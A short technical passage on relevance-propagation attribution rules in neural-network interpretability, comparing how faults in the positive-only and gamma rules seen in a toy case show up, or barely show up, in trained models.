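A fault found in a toy case can also be negligible in a trained model. On the neuron that computes $x_1 - x_2$, the positive-only rule gives scores of 2 and 0 at the input (3, 1), but the leave-one-out values are 3 and −1. The gamma rule fails there too, giving 2.73 and −0.73 if its extra weight is 0.25.

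Higgs and colleagues applied each of these two rules in one layer of the Lorenz network and used the epsilon rule elsewhere. The gamma rule's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, so its fault had little visible effect. The positive-only rule's scores had a correlation of 0.68. Higgs and colleagues explain the 0.95 by saying that the gamma rule reduces to something like gradient times input on ReLU networks, but by their own formula this happens only as the extra weight approaches zero. The fault could return in a network where every layer used the gamma rule with a larger extra weight.

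A small effect in one trained model doesn't show that the effect will be small in others. The choice between the CP-LRP and AttnLRP attention rules hardly mattered in STATE, but it changed the perturbation result by about 15% on the Gemma 2-based model.
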